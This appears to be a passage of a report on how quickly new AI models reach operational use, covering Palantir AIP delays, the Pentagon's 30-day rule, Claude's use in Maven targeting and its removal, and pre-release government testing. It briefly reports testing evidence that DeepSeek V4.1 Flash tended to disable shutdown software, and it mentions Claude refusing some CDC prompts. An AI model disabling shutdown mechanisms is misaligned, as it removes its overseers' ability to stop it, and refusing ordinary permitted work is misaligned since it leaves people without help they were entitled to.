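| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 5 |
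| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October 2026 | 3 November 2026 | 17 |

The count for GPT-5.6 starts when OpenAI made it generally available, not when it had its limited release in June. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still in preview at Google when it reached AIP, although Palantir told customers it would behave there like any generally available model.

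The three models from the summer of 2025 took 14 to 27 days, and the six from February to August 2026 took 5 to 8. Differences of a day or two mean little, because every AIP announcement in the table came on a Tuesday or a Thursday. A model that was ready on a Friday would have been announced at least four days later.

Getting models directly from OpenAI may have contributed to the improvement, but these dates don't show that it did. In November 2025 Palantir let customers whose data must stay in the United States get models directly from OpenAI as well as through Microsoft's Azure, and said new OpenAI models would arrive sooner by the direct route. But GPT-5 had already been available by both routes in August, when it took 14 days, and GPT-5.6 arrived by both on the same day.

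The table also makes AIP look faster than it is, because it includes only models that Palantir added fairly soon. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, and Palantir announced it for AIP on 4 August 2026, seven to eight months later. By then DeepSeek had released V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was quicker but still took more than twice as long as most American models that year. One advantage of this delay was that Fangcun AI had finished testing the model nine days before the AIP announcement, so there was already evidence that it tended to disable shutdown software. A customer that adopted Opus 5 on its sixth day had far less time to learn from outsiders.

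An announcement can also come well after a model is available. On 5 August 2025, Palantir listed GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet as "recently" added, without giving dates. GPT-4.1 had been available through OpenAI's API since 14 April, so Palantir could have taken up to 113 days to add it.

Some customers instead get a model after the announcement. When Palantir announced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it warned that availability depended on software updates reaching each customer and on the customer's settings. The figures in the table are therefore good estimates of when AIP customers heard that they could have a model, but they don't show when anyone used it for real work.

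### Cloud services that list models on release day

Some of the cloud services that supply AIP take less than a week to offer a new model. Amazon Bedrock offered Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the days Anthropic released them. Microsoft offered GPT-5 on Azure on 7 August 2025, and its subsidiary GitHub began a public preview of the model in its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day. AIP customers heard about GPT-5 two weeks later.

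A cloud company can offer a model on release day only if the developer cooperates beforehand. Someone has to install the model or connect the service to the developer's machines, check that requests work and set a price. DeepSeek released R1 without a same-day launch on the American clouds, and Microsoft took nine days to offer it and Amazon took ten. Palantir's usual delay in 2026 was similar, so a large platform may need about a week when it starts work on release day.

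Some customers get access even earlier. When Microsoft announced GPT-6 Astra in Foundry, its service for building AI applications, it quoted the coding software company Replit on what the model could do. Replit had presumably tried Astra before the announcement. A customer that has already tested a model could start using it as soon as it is listed.

Same-day listing doesn't always mean an earlier start. If Bedrock lists a model on release day and AIP lists it a week later, an AIP customer whose data is already connected can start two weeks before a Bedrock customer that needs three weeks to connect its data.

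One cloud can also offer the same model on different terms. AWS (2026) offers Claude Opus 5 through Bedrock with zero data retention by default, so the service does not keep customers' prompts and answers. Customers can also use the model through Claude Platform on AWS, which includes Anthropic's own features, but they have to request zero retention there. A hospital that may not leave patient data with a supplier could therefore start quickly on Bedrock but need an extra agreement to use Claude Platform on AWS.

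### Regions, government systems and a missing model

Many AIP customers must keep their data in one region or in an environment approved for government work, so they often cannot use a model when Palantir first announces it. The second table shows which of these customers Palantir included when it announced each model.

| Model | AIP announcement | Customers restricted to the EU | US government levels |
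|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21 August 2025 | Included | None listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 February 2026 | Included | None listed |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 July 2026 | Included, through Google | IL2 and IL4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 July 2026 | Not included | None listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 July 2026 | Included | None listed |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20 August 2026 | Included | IL2, IL4 and IL5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 20 August 2026 | Not included | None listed |
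| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 24 November 2026 | Not included | None listed |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 24 November 2026 | Included | IL2, IL4 and IL5 |

Palantir announced GPT-5 to European customers with this restriction after 14 days but left them out of its GPT-5.6 announcement, even though it had become faster overall. The reason is often the model's supplier, since Palantir can offer a model in a region only if a provider runs it there. xAI is Grok's only supplier, and in April Palantir (2026) limited Grok 4.20 to the United States and "other supported regions".

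Some regional delays are short. British customers got Claude Sonnet 4.6 two days after the first announcement, once Amazon could serve them. Palantir announced Gemini 4 Argon separately for British customers on 24 November, with the model running in London.

Government customers used to wait much longer. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API on 14 April 2025, but Palantir did not announce it for IL2, IL4 and IL5 until 18 November, 218 days later. By then, commercial customers had been able to use GPT-5 for 89 days. The officials who received GPT-4.1 were therefore starting with a model that other customers already had reason to replace, but people had also had seven months to find its faults.

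For Google's models, that gap has nearly closed. On 30 June 2026, Palantir opened IL5 environments to Gemini models through Google's cloud. A month later, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite still reached only IL2 and IL4. In August, however, Gemini 3.7 Flash became available at IL2, IL4 and IL5 on the same day as for commercial customers, and so did the Gemini 4 models in November. Once a supplier has a route into the protected environment, its new models can apparently use it without a long separate wait. OpenAI's models have been less consistent. GPT-5.6 Luna later reached IL5, but Palantir announced GPT-6.2 only for commercial customers.

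Claude Fable 5 is the most striking exception. When PellaML asked on Palantir's forum about its absence from AIP, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 were missing too. Palantir announced those two on 14 July, but none of its July or August announcements included Fable 5. By 27 August, Fable 5 had been on general release for 79 days.

Claude Opus 5 fits PellaML's suspicion that Anthropic's data retention requirement was the obstacle. Opus 5 also came from Anthropic, but Amazon offered it with zero retention, and it was in AIP within six days. Palantir never confirmed the reason, though, and Fable 5's suspension that summer may also have played a part. If retention was the obstacle, then however fast engineers worked, either Anthropic had to change its terms or Palantir had to break a promise to its customers.

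### What customers do next

PellaML wanted the new models partly so that it could use AIP's testing tools to compare them on its own tasks, which it could not do until the models reached AIP. A customer can try a model elsewhere while it waits, but usually without its own data, tools and permissions. So when Palantir cuts its delay from two weeks to one, the customer can start its system tests a week earlier and loses no time for them, provided that it still does them before using the model.

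The University of Texas at Austin's *UT Spark* page describes a service that gives the university access to language models running on Azure. A central team tests each new model and releases it only after judging it acceptable, so the university warns users that they may get a model later than the general public.

The team also planned to keep two versions from each supplier running. Once GPT-5 had passed, for example, the team would remove GPT-4o, keep GPT-4.1 and add GPT-5. A lecturer who had built an exercise around GPT-4.1 could then try it with GPT-5 while the old version still worked. But each new version would replace the oldest. If a supplier released a model every four months and the team approved each one, a version would last about eight months at the university. Anyone who skipped one comparison could lose the model they relied on at the next change.

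UT Austin does not describe its tests or give their usual length, so the delay could be days or months. A central team can check whether a model follows the university's rules and handles common tasks, but it can't test everything that thousands of staff and students might do with a general chat service. For example, only the chemistry department is likely to find out whether the model marks chemistry homework correctly. The rule does guarantee that somebody at the university decides to accept each model, which is the check that other platforms' default settings tend to remove.

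AIP customers can create a similar gate. In August 2025, Palantir explained how an administrator can set a project's allowance for all models to zero and then grant capacity only to approved ones. In its example, Claude 4 Sonnet gets 30% of the organization's capacity, GPT-4.1 gets 25%, and the project cannot use any other model. The project cannot use a new model until an administrator adds it. Since July 2026, administrators have also been able to set limits for groups of users, so they could give a few testers a large allowance before other staff start to rely on the model.

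When a platform offers a new model sooner, the time from release to use shrinks proportionally most for the customers that spend the least time testing. Suppose a hospital always tests a model for four weeks after its platform offers it. If the platform's delay falls from two weeks to one, the hospital starts using the model 35 days after release instead of 42, a 17% reduction. A bank that switches on the first day the platform offers the model would start after 7 days instead of 14, a 50% reduction.

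Palantir has also been automating the customer's part of the work. In November 2025 it added a tool that sorts failed test cases by likely cause and proposes changes to the prompt, so a person who used to read 40 failures one by one could start with a few groups. In August 2026, Palantir went further with AIP Evolve, which uses teams of AI agents to improve a customer's AI system, for instance by moving it to a cheaper model. The customer sets the goal, supplies test cases, decides how far the new answers may differ from the old ones and limits what the agents may change. The agents make changes, run the tests and present a proposal with evidence, which a person reviews before it takes effect.

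Palantir says early users have moved work to open models this way. Migration could then take hours instead of the days an engineer needed, and it would include testing by default. But its safety would depend heavily on the test cases. If they don't include angry customers, illegible scans or patients with two diseases, the agents can meet the target with a model that handles all of these badly. The reviewer would see a high score and might have little reason to look further.

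### The case that adoption stays slow

All these dates concern organizations that already use AI platforms. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, however fast the models improve. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. They argue that the speed of adoption depends on how fast people learn new habits, organizations rearrange their work and lawmakers change rules. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

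They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, as in hospitals. Epic, a supplier of medical records software, developed a tool to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones a doctor already suspected. A hospital that has had this experience has good reason to delay adopting the next supplier's tool.

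Sellers of DeepSeek machines in China said testing, repairs and staff training could take months after a customer announced its purchase. Claude took four to eight months to get from commercial release to Palantir's classified environment, even though that environment was already approved.

Human review can also take up most of a task's time. In August 2026, Palantir illustrated a monitoring tool with an invented workflow that spent 98% of its running time waiting for a person's final approval. A model that finished its part instantly would shorten the whole process by at most 2%. Palantir presented the wait as something a customer might want to reduce, but in a hospital or a bank the review may be the main safeguard, and an organization that keeps it gains little from hurrying to adopt a faster model.

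On this view, the fall from 14 days to 7 in AIP hardly matters, because it takes years to decide what a model should do, change the work around it and learn when to trust it.

### Changing models without a new adoption decision

But an organization has to adopt AI for a given task only once, while it may change models several times a year. A hospital might spend 18 months approving an assistant for writing clinical notes. If its supplier then changes the model every four months, the assistant will be on its fourth model a year after approval. The hospital would have been slow to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but the fourth model may have reached its patients' records within days of release. A survey of adoption would record the initial approval but not the later model changes.

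The later changes can happen without anyone at the hospital choosing them. Some suppliers upgrade retiring models automatically or select a model for each request. AIP has a less obvious route through functions, which are small programs that customers build and other applications use. A function may call a model. Applications can be set to accept new versions of a function automatically, and Palantir noted in August 2025 that these applications pick up a new stable version immediately. If an engineer replaces the model inside one function and publishes the result, ten applications could start relying on the new model the same day without any decision by the people responsible for them. Palantir added a setting that requires a code review before engineers can publish a stable version, but the reviewer may know little about the ten applications.

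This reply to the slow-adoption argument works best for chat assistants and for services where the supplier picks the model. It is weaker for most work in AIP, where an existing workflow keeps its old model until somebody replaces it. An organization satisfied with its system may leave it alone until the model's retirement date. Being able to switch in a week then mainly helps an organization that starts late meet the deadline.

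There is also little evidence about how fast established users switch models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash became the most-used model on OpenRouter within a week of its release, which shows that many developers switch very quickly. But developers on a service built for comparing models are probably among the fastest to switch, and much of their use may be experimental. We can't infer from their behavior how long a bank keeps the model it uses to read loan applications.

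The two arguments are therefore closer than they seem, and differ mainly over whether an organization should treat a new model inside an approved system as a new system. If a hospital requires new tests on its own cases before each change, as UT Austin does in a general way, it restores part of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If it treats the change as routine maintenance, patients can learn little about the model now in use from the hospital's slow and careful first approval.

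Organizations could measure their own release-to-use intervals. Since November 2025, Palantir has let AIP customers see each call a workflow makes to a language model, with the prompt, the answer and the time. For each workflow, a customer could subtract a new model's release date from the first day the model handled real work. The run history goes back only seven days, so the customer would have to start exporting the records before the next model arrives.

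## January to August 2026: the Pentagon's 30-day rule and Claude in the Iran war

Few organizations measure how long they take to start using a new model. In January 2026 the US Defense Department set itself a target of being able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. By the end of August it had missed that target with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on GenAI.mil, its main AI portal. During the same months the military used Claude in a war against Iran, while officials were under orders to remove Claude.

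### The memorandum of 9 January

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set the rule in a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth to senior leaders. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, to agree with AI companies on a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". Deployment within 30 days would be "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. A supplier that needs 45 days to prepare a model for a military network could therefore lose a contract to one that needs 25, even if the slower supplier spends the extra time on testing.

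Hegseth did not define "deployed", which could mean that staff can select a model or that they rely on it in their work. He asked for a schedule that makes deployment possible, so the rule probably concerns making models available on platforms. It doesn't require every unit to switch to each new model. But he wanted the department to be able to update models quickly "across all echelons", and the public text makes no exception for riskier tasks.

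He also told the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, ATOs, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth counted testing and approval among the obstacles, rather than only wanting to remove what delays them. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive "non-statutory" requirements, meaning those not set by an act of Congress.

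The CDAO would measure how quickly projects deployed AI, how much people used it and how it affected missions. Future funding would depend mainly on the last two. Hegseth also asked for benchmarks of a model's "objectivity". He did not ask for error rates, although the measures of effects on missions could include errors.

### The case for speed and the case against

Hegseth argued that military AI is a race that the faster learner will win. He wrote that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old when new ones become smarter and more robust every day. He concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but the term usually means that a model does what its developers and users intend.

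The drawback of waiting is that an organization keeps using its old model, faults included. If newer models made fewer mistakes in summarizing reports, for example, the long delays for government customers on Palantir's AIP left those customers with worse summaries than they could have had. Hegseth also wanted to give operators tools and gather feedback "within days not years". OpenAI learned much of what it knew about the misuse of GPT-3 from watching people use it.

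Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* criticizes the strategy for never mentioning the ethical use of AI. Hegseth ordered officials to add standard "any lawful use" wording to AI contracts within 180 days. Defense One argues that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard for any use of force, whereas the department had long preferred "meaningful human control" over autonomy in war. Hegseth did not withdraw that preference, so commanders could interpret it differently or ignore it. The article acknowledges that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also promoted rapid adoption of commercial models.

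An expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* calls the models "not yet fully reliable" and warns of overconfidence in them.

Hegseth offered no evidence for his comparison of the two risks, and the balance must differ from task to task. Somebody can correct a travel form that a model filled in badly, but if a model helps to misidentify a building, people may die before anyone notices. The rule sets the same deadline for both tasks, although his argument is much more convincing for the travel form.

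Thirty days can be enough for a serious evaluation if the tests already exist. METR's usual minimum is one to two weeks. But the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice would take up 28 of the 30 days, leaving two for approval, installation and training. The department could gain time by arranging to receive models before their public release, and Hegseth's delivery schedule could include this early access.

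### What testing remained compulsory

Hegseth did not abolish any test by name, and his board cannot waive testing that the law requires. Systems still need an ATO, and he asked only for faster "reciprocity", under which one part of the department accepts an approval that another has granted. But he did not list the tests that the law requires. Some of the department's requirements come from its own guidance, such as DISA's conditions for the Impact Levels, and the board might be able to waive some of these. No such waiver appears in the published accounts of GenAI.mil and Maven, the military's targeting system.

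Security testing continued. A former defense official told Nextgov that preparing a model for GenAI.mil is "arduous" (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). DISA builds a separate environment, which involves finding computing capacity, tracking users' security conditions and anticipating what they will ask. The National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out.

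The department also tested how models behave. The best evidence is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. In it, the US District Court for the Northern District of California treats as undisputed that cloud companies and the department test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They check its security, give it prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its behaviour with that of other models and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations.

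An inherited security approval was therefore not enough to put a new version of Claude into military operations. But the court did not identify the rule that requires the evaluations or say how long they take. It is unclear whether the board could waive them, or whether they could be finished within 30 days.

These tests matter more than they would for a commercial customer because Anthropic can't watch for faults afterwards. Military users have Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and Anthropic can't see their prompts. A safeguard records how risky each prompt seems, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see those records either. If Claude makes the same mistake in 50 military offices, the department has to notice the pattern itself.

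A model can also be unsuitable for an agency even when it works as designed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A trial with a sample of the agency's own questions would probably have revealed the refusals.

The office in charge of the department's wider rules for responsible AI had few people to enforce them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. Some of the problems began before Hegseth's memorandum. A working council that shares advice across the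 department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

### GenAI.mil: announced, available, in use

GenAI.mil lets military and civilian staff use commercial models for sensitive unclassified work at Impact Level 5. It opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini for Government, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Officials said other models would follow, but early reports overstated how close two of them were to being added.

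MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that the military versions of ChatGPT and Grok both launched on GenAI.mil on 31 August. In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* had described Grok as added three days before Christmas and ChatGPT as "now" deploying. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), dated 9 February, also described the company as "joining the other frontier AI labs" on the portal. On 2 July, Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) was still reporting plans for new models.

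| Product | Announced for GenAI.mil | Launched there | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | 9 December 2025 | 9 December 2025 | 0 |
| Grok for Government | 22 December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 252 |
| ChatGPT Mil | 9 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 203 |
| Claude | December 2025, as a later addition | Not launched | |

The Christmas news about Grok apparently concerned an agreement. Nextgov reported that officials had signed one in December but had announced no formal deployment since. In January, Hegseth also promised to put Grok on the department's networks, including classified ones. Some staff may have tried it before August, but the official launch gives the first firm date for its general availability on the portal.

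Work on deploying ChatGPT began around the time of the February announcement. In June an OpenAI official still expected to deploy it in "early July", but it launched almost two months after that. The published accounts do not show how much of the 203 days went to testing and how much to building the environment.

At launch, ChatGPT Mil offered staff a GPT-5.4 model, and GPT-5.6 Terra would come "soon", a person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI had made GPT-5.6, its newest model, generally available on 9 July, 53 days before the launch, so the department missed its 30-day target by at least 23 days. GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April, so the model staff received was probably more than 130 days old.

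ChatGPT Mil is an imperfect test of the rule, however. Hegseth made speed a criterion for future purchases, but the Department of War's launch release dates its partnership with OpenAI to 2025. The first installation also involved work that later updates can reuse, as Palantir's same-day delivery of newer Gemini models to Level 5 suggests.

The date GPT-5.6 reached GenAI.mil would be more informative, but neither OpenAI nor the department appears to have announced it. In November, MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* described soldiers building tools on platforms including GenAI.mil and Maven, but gave no model versions. The launch announcements for Gemini and Grok also gave none, so outsiders cannot check whether the department met the 30-day rule for those models.

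The department's user figures are weak evidence of operational use. GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users in February and more than 1.7 million by the end of August, but these totals would include anyone who logged in just once. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that a pop-up advertised the portal on its first day, and that some staff wondered whether hackers had sent it. Hegseth had told everyone to "log in, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately".

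Accounts from particular units are better evidence than login counts because they describe real staff work. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) cites testimony to Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Such an order normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The department was describing its own success, and the testimony as reported includes no assessment of the order's quality.

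OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they do not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. A delay in adding a new model there mostly means that staff write documents and plan supplies with an older one. Claude, however, was already part of a system that helps commanders choose what to bomb.

### How Claude became part of Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System lets users find and attack targets from one screen. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models label possible targets, and analysts check the labels. A user can select a target, see which forces could strike it, compare their distance, fuel and time, order the strike and watch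 the result.

Much of this predates language models. Claude entered Maven through AIP, after Palantir brought it to classified networks in November 2024. In Maven, AIP lets users ask questions in ordinary language, analyse uploaded documents and build assistants that draw on military data. A former technology chief for Maven said that language models can also take in thousands of detections from image-recognition models and look for patterns over time. Few other models were available on classified networks, so Maven's language features had relied on Claude.

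The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

### Did Claude propose targets?

Reports disagree about Claude's role. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the system containing Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian added that Palantir's system recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate ranked lists of targets.

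Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes a smaller role for Claude. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it reports that Claude helps synchronize Maven's other modules and models but does not directly recommend targets. It compares Claude to a sophisticated interface that simplifies the operator's work. It also notes that several of Maven's functions predate large language models, so Maven appears able to work without Claude.

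Both accounts may be right, because the Post's claims, as The Decoder relays them, are about the whole system. Maven could have suggested hundreds of targets while Claude only passed requests and results between Maven's parts. But nobody has published the prompts or logs that would show what Claude did, and Defense One infers part of its account from Maven's history.

Even a coordinating role could influence a strike. Suppose an officer asks for every missile battery near a town, and Claude searches three databases but misses a fourth that lists a nearby hospital. Every battery on the officer's screen might be real, but the hospital would be missing. Testing for this hypothetical failure would require running Claude inside Maven with realistic data. The court's account of the department's evaluations mentions prompts that resemble real tasks, but not whether testers used the full targeting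 system.

A much-quoted result from military exercises is unlikely to reflect Claude's contribution. Using Maven, about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The exercises took place in 2023 and 2024, and the assessment dates from 2024.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to Klare. US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and US intelligence had not recorded the change.

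It is unclear whether AI contributed to the targeting of the school. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school had got onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he also quotes officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Defense One argues that Maven let planners move faster than they could check their information.

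Somebody had to compare the outdated record with recent images to find the problem. Testing Claude alone would not have revealed it, and a better language model would not have corrected it by itself. Department policy requires people to select every target, but Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that their approval could become "a mere formality" if they rely too much on the machine.

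The pace of the strikes makes this worry reasonable. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. But staff can prepare lists before a war and check many targets at once, so we can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on a particular building.

### No version number, no interval

None of these accounts identifies the version of Claude in Maven, so nobody can use them to calculate the time from release to use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found only that the department had used Claude Gov models since March 2025, and gave no version number.

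How long the model had been public when the bombing began depends on which one Maven was running. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Palantir had brought to classified networks in 2024, had been public for 618 days. A model released alongside Claude Opus 4.6 would have been public for 23 days. A Claude Gov model might have no public release date, since Anthropic makes those models for national security customers.

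Before the first strikes on Iran, reports had already described the military's use of Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude had also reached classified networks more than a year before Hegseth wrote his memorandum, so its use in Iran is not evidence that the 30-day rule speeds up adoption.

### Removing Claude

The dispute that led the government to ban Claude began with talks about adding it to GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Anthropic did not believe Claude was safe for either use, based on how the model had been trained and tested.

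The disagreement was partly about who decides when a model is fit for a task. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said suppliers would never have a veto over the department. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, but would not approve uses he thought the technology could not handle reliably. Anthropic's restrictions were contract terms, and the company could not have enforced them technically because it had no access to the deployed model.

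On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. The bombing of Iran began the next day, and the military kept using Claude. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the government would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying it until a replacement was ready.

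Civilian agencies removed Claude much faster. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had stopped offering Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. An agency can block a website or take a chatbot off a menu within hours, but the military had to replace a component that other software relied on, and its networks had few alternatives. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily".

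On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Four days later, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a "program of record", a formal programme in the Pentagon's budget. The department was therefore extending its commitment to Maven while looking for another language model to use in it. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide models on classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

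On 27 August, six months after Trump's order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The court also said officials had not explained why the department's own tests could not detect hidden biases in Claude. The ruling left the department free to choose its suppliers and did not require anyone to keep using Claude.

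But in a second case, under a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on 25 September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the two judges in the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

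The appeals ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude, in ETV Bharat's words. The removal was apparently unfinished 210 days after Trump's order, although no source gives the date Maven stopped using Claude or confirms that it has. The removal was far slower than an ordinary model change in AIP, but not clearly slower than Claude's original move to classified networks, which took up to eight months.

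Hegseth's memorandum contains a partial remedy. He told programme managers to buy AI systems with open, modular connections so that they could replace components at commercial speed. This would help the department install new models within 30 days and remove a model with a serious fault. But to replace that model, the department would still need a second one already tested and approved on the same network. Michael said the military would "never again" depend on a single model.

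## April to July 2026: government review and staged release for the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI began holding back their strongest models while the Defense Department was trying to get new models sooner. Developers had released models in stages before, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. But in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and did not release it to the public, and by July the US government was helping to decide who could use a new model and when.

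### What partners did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to organizations that could use that ability to repair their own products, through a programme called Project Glasswing. R&D World (2026) counts roughly 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. In the first month, Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier version of Claude had found. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used it to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

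Mozilla changed a widely used browser based on the model's findings, so this was operational use before public release. Mozilla has no release-to-use interval because there was no public release to count from. The task also suited a model that few people had tried, because an engineer who gets a false report from Mythos Preview loses some time but can discard it before anyone changes the browser.

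The figures do not show how much safer the partners' users became. The model flagged more than 10,000 zero-days of high or critical severity across all partners, but each flaw stays open until somebody writes a fix and users install it. The defenders' head start was also short. Less than three months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, claimed that the new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text.

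### CAISI's agreements with five developers

Government testers could already examine some models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. CAISI had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released.

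Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If an ordinary model refuses to write an attack, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. Staff from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement mentions neither a minimum testing time nor any power to delay a release.

### The order of 2 June

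President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set out a more specific arrangement. It applies to "covered frontier models" but leaves the definition to officials, who must develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A model that was dangerous because of its biology capabilities but poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the order.

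Under the order, a developer could give government testers access to a covered model at most 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". That release may come weeks before the public one. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, government access could begin on 1 September, 61 days before public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered only five would also be within the order's terms. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes access "for 30 days before deployment", which omits that 30 days is a maximum and that the period ends at the release to partners.

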